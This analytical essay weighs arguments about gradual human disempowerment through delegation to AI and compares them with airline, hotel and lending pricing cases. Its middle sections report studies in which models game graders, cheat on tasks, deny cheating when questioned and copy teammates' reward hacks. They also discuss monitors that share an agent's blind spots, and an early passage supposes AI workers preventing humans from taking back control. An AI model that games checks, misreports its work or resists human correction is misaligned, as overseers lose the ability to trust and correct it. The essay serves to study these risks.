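Christiano's first scenario concerns goals that are easy to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. The same method cannot help Bob decide whether to vote for her, because nobody can quickly measure whether he has decided well. Christiano also distinguishes reducing reported crime from preventing crime, and increasing wealth on paper from increasing control over resources. Machine learning makes the measurable goals much easier to pursue. Society would come to rely on proxies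 that gradually diverge from what people want, and human reasoning would lose influence over where society is heading.

In his second scenario, training accidentally produces systems that try to expand their own influence, which eventually causes a sudden breakdown.

The subprime market, where credit scores became less reliable once lenders relied on them alone, resembles the first scenario on a small scale. But investors and regulators eventually noticed, and Congress changed the law. Christiano's scenario requires people to lose the ability to make such corrections. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he explained that this could happen once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, because they would have no other way to get it done and the AI workers could stop them from going back.

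*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the broader argument that people could lose influence over society even if no AI seeks power. According to the paper, economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human labor and thought, so they cannot neglect people's basic needs for long. If AI replaces most of that labor, both forms of influence weaken. Where markets or governments already reward something harmful, AI could pursue it more effectively. A loss of influence in one area would also spread to others, since companies can use economic power to shape laws and public opinion.

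Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push companies to give AI more control, because those that insist on strict human oversight would lose business to those that don't. Firms and workers would also invest less in skills they expected AI to replace, which would make those skills easier to replace. In a milder outcome, people stay wealthy but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In a worse one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

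The history of revenue management supports the argument about competition, since airlines rushed to buy the software after People Express failed. It doesn't test the central claim, because American Airlines still needed people to buy its seats, and its optimizer relied on human analysts. Using this history to predict what firms will do in an economy that hardly needs workers is like using a default model fitted to one period to predict defaults in another, when lenders behave differently.

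Firms can also depend on a system without permanently losing control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that accumulated delegation leads to such a loss only if people also lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. None of the pricing and credit cases comes close to meeting that condition. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines how people use AI models, similarly says that deferring to AI need not disempower a person unless it distorts their view of reality or leads to judgments that do not reflect their values.

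### Who would lose power, and who would resist

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the convincing accounts of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI (AI that does not pursue what people want) or end with a small group of people in control. If AI does all the work, the income still goes to whoever owns it. Those owners could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and only a fairly small number of companies and governments would need to cooperate to prevent it. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

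*The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, whose author also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, gives a reason for doubt. Even if everyone had a perfectly loyal AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve problems that require cooperation. If several states in an arms race each sent an AI diplomat, the diplomats might negotiate an end to the race or might compete to commit to threats first. The author is unsure which is more likely, and thinks it depends on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. Apartment pricing offers a small clue. If Calder-Wang and Kim are right, better software helped landlords act together, but at their tenants' expense.

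Ownership may not guarantee control either. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, though the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. But British monarchs lost that power partly through civil war and revolution, so their history is a poor example of losing authority without noticing.

Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. If the AI is well aligned and more competent than people, refusing to defer to it could be a serious mistake. The hotels that kept control of their prices are a modest example of this mistake. Because the process would be gradual, Davidson expects people to understand it better as it unfolds and to use AI to help them respond.

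A related objection is that partly aligned AI would not last. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo earlier damage, while people who had lost the power to undo it would go on to lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that the period he described might be brief. He also said at the time that people would probably solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe.

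Davidson's attempt to strengthen the argument fits the pricing cases better than the original argument does. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies selling systems that do not seek power but flatter their users and play down long-term risks. Firms and individuals that hand over more control gain an advantage, then adopt beliefs that justify having done so. Nobody intends the outcome. Landlords who widened the limits on automatic rent changes similarly handed over more control, though they did not need to change their beliefs about the value of human control.

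Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these accounts include only feedback that makes the problem worse. They describe a society that slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often organized against new technologies or changed how others used them. Jedlička expects the prospect of advanced AI to provoke major social conflict, perhaps before the technology arrives.

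The recent cases support this objection. Renters sued RealPage, and the company later agreed to limits on its software. Senators wrote to Delta 11 days after its president discussed AI pricing with investors. But in both cases people objected because they expected to pay more. A borrower wrongly refused by a model may never learn that other lenders would have made the same mistake, and a passenger has no reason to protest when an airline's forecast spirals down. Opposition is therefore likely to slow some kinds of delegation much more than others.

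### Systems that respond to what their overseers check

An airline's optimizer could do little more than open and close fares, and it made the same calculation whether or not anyone would check the result. An AI agent can write code, send messages and operate other software. It may also have learned during training what its overseers look for.

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores their outputs and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A model can score well by doing what its developers want or by working out what the grader rewards. The two are impossible to tell apart as long as the grader rewards the right behavior.

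In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed what a model believed about its grader to test whether it was seeking reward. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise to a supervisor. Changing an optimizer's recommendation could similarly show whether a firm defers to the optimizer or independently agrees with it.

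A version of OpenAI's o3 from late in its training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. More training therefore made the model much more sensitive to what it thought the grader rewarded. These versions had received no safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks, so the percentages do not describe a product a bank could buy.

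The result still weakens the case for trusting performance on tests. A bank can judge a scorecard by comparing its predictions with later repayments, because the scorecard treats a test file like any other. An agent that responds to what it expects a grader to reward could pass the bank's tests and behave differently on work that nobody scores.

Released models vary widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, a security startup, publishes the results of its safety tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Averaged over 25 scenarios, agents cheated on ordinary tasks in 0.8% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% with Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reported a rate of 62.8% for an older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash.

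If a firm gave agents 10,000 tasks a day that resembled these scenarios, it would get about 80 dishonest results a day at the lowest rate and 1,860 at a rate of 18.6%. The low rates are good evidence that developers can greatly reduce cheating. They also give a firm a reason to compare suppliers, if it cares about the kind of cheating the tests measure and does not simply buy the cheapest model.

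### Stated reasons and AI reviewers

A lender can ask an AI agent why it refused an applicant and get an answer in plain English, which a scorecard cannot give, but the answer may be false. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most did not admit it when questioned.

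Reading a model's written reasoning helps only partly. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. An overseer who looked only for explicit mentions would have missed some of those actions.

A firm can also test the reasons an AI agent gives. If the agent attributes a refusal to missed payments, the lender can remove them from the file and run the application again. The lender cannot easily do this with a loan officer, who would remember the first file.

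Agents can influence decisions that people still make. Older pricing software usually offered one number to accept or reject. An agent that instead presents three pricing strategies and describes the risks of each shapes the manager's choice before the manager compares them. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to argue that such a system can gain real authority while managers keep the right to sign off.

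On the other hand, AI could greatly reduce the time people spend on review. A property manager has no time to examine the 3,600 prices for a single floor plan, but a second AI system could check them all and pass the strangest to a person. This is probably the best reason to expect firms to keep more control over advanced AI than they kept over older software.

An AI reviewer helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Suppose an agent makes 200 errors in 10,000 decisions and a reviewer catches 90% of them, so 20 get through. If the reviewer runs on the same model as the agent and cannot recognize half of the errors, it catches 90% of the other 100, and 110 get through.

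Rejecting a bad result may also fail to stop other agents from copying it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of those that had seen no earlier work.

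A reviewer that rejects every copy would still prevent most of the damage, and a firm could keep rejected work out of the records its agents share. But the firm would have to track both the cheats the agents attempt and those the reviewer catches, because a rise in rejections could mean that the reviewer is working well or that the agents are getting worse.

### What airlines, hotels and lenders delegate now

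Delta Air Lines, a prominent current example, uses pricing technology from Fetcherr, an Israeli company founded in 2019. About a year into their partnership, Delta was pricing 1% of its network this way, according to Aviation Week's *Generative AI 'Super Analyst' May Change How Airlines Set Prices*. By July 2025, AI was involved in about 3% of its fares, Fortune reported in *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI* (2025). That month Delta's president, Glen Hauenstein, told investors that the goal was about 20% by the end of the year (quoted in Boynton, *Airline AI Pricing Uproar Reflects Growing Concerns*).

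It is less clear how much the software decides. Hauenstein compared it to "a super analyst" that works around the clock, and said Delta would eventually have a price for "you, the individual". In a July 2025 letter published by Sen. Warner's office, senators objected that such pricing could raise each customer's fare to a personal "pain point". Delta replied that it had never used, tested or planned individual fares based on customers' personal data, according to PYMNTS's *Delta Says AI Speeds up Market Analysis to Price Airfares*. On its website, Delta said it was evaluating Fetcherr's recommendations in test markets to assist its analysts.

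Delta's reply addresses the complaint about personal data but leaves open whether its analysts really make the decisions. In a November 2025 letter released by the Office of Rep. Chuy García (2025), House members complained that Delta had not answered the senators' substantive questions. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* asks whether the models are optimized for revenue per flight or revenue per customer over time. The two targets could lead to quite different prices for a loyal customer who urgently needs a ticket.

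Fetcherr promises more in its marketing than Delta has described. In a blog post quoted by Georgetown Law, the company looks forward to "segments of one" across an airline's entire network. This is a sales claim about future pricing, not evidence of what any airline does. Aviation Week also lists Azul, Royal Air Maroc, Viva Aerobus, Virgin Atlantic and WestJet as customers, but this does not show how many prices each airline lets the software set.

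Delta's rollout was more careful than Zillow's. According to PaxEx.Aero, Hauenstein described trying a $20 increase on fares to Tokyo, and perhaps $40, to see whether Delta lost market share. He warned that bad data could make the system "very dangerous" and said Delta was limiting how much revenue it put at risk at any one time. He also called the early results "amazingly favorable", though this is Delta's own assessment. A firm that expands in small steps can still come to defer to the system, but it is more likely to notice failures while they are small.

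In 2025, Fetcherr was still planning its expansion into hotels. Its co-founder Robby Nissan said the company would move into "hospitality, car rentals, cruises, whatever" after establishing itself with airlines. Hotels already use older software that recommends or sets room prices, so a new supplier would not have to persuade them to accept automated pricing in principle.

Lending has gone further. Upstart already automates most of its approvals, but it uses a specialized prediction model rather than an agent that chooses its own steps. The OCC's new framework shows that the regulator considers agents in credit decisions important enough to supervise, but it does not show how many banks let an agent approve or refuse a loan.

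### Why the record may mislead

Failures are better documented than successes. Lawsuits made public the accounts of RealPage's morning routine and Zillow's price overlays. A landlord who switched off automatic acceptance after a bad month, or a bank that corrected a cut-off, would probably not appear in any public document. The documented cases therefore make late failures and costly reversals look more common than they were.

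Records of AI agents have the same problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. The site rates 41% as causing no real damage and 3.4% as severe, and describes the reports as unverified. The collection shows what can go wrong but not how often. The reported failure rate would be about 0.36% if the reports came from a million tasks, and about 0.00036% if they came from a billion. Many users also never notice or report a failure.

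Selection bias can also make delegation look better than it was. The estimates of what revenue management earned came mostly from people who built or sold it, and lenders cannot count the applicants they refused who would have repaid. Revenue management and credit scoring have long histories to study because firms kept using them. Software that staff rejected in its first year is missing from this evidence, so these two fields probably overstate how often firms come to defer.

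The most useful evidence comes from studies that did not select a firm for its failures. Hortaçsu and colleagues examined an ordinary, profitable airline, and Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca covered Zara's managers in 56 countries. Neither study found staff simply obeying the software. These studies support the prediction that firms will rely on systems they only partly understand, but not the prediction that staff will stop interfering with them.

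### Predictions that could prove wrong

The argument would be more useful if it could fail. Four predictions follow from the parts that hold up best:

1. By the end of 2028, most large firms that use AI agents for routine pricing or lending will let decisions within preset limits take effect without individual approval. A representative survey would refute this if it found that most of these firms still had a person approve every decision.
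2. Staff will depart from an AI system's decisions less often when the decisions take effect by default than when staff must enter them. A field experiment that randomly assigned the same kind of staff to both arrangements, and was large enough to detect a modest difference, would refute this if it found none.
3. Firms that introduce AI reviewers will mostly use them to reduce the number of people who check decisions, instead of giving the same people more time for difficult cases. Staffing records from a broad sample of firms would refute this if most had kept or increased their human review staff two years later.
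4. Airlines that come to price at least half of their network with AI will correct or briefly suspend it when conditions change, but none will choose to return to its earlier system for a full year before the end of 2030. A single airline that did so, without a law, a court or the loss of its supplier forcing it to, would refute this.
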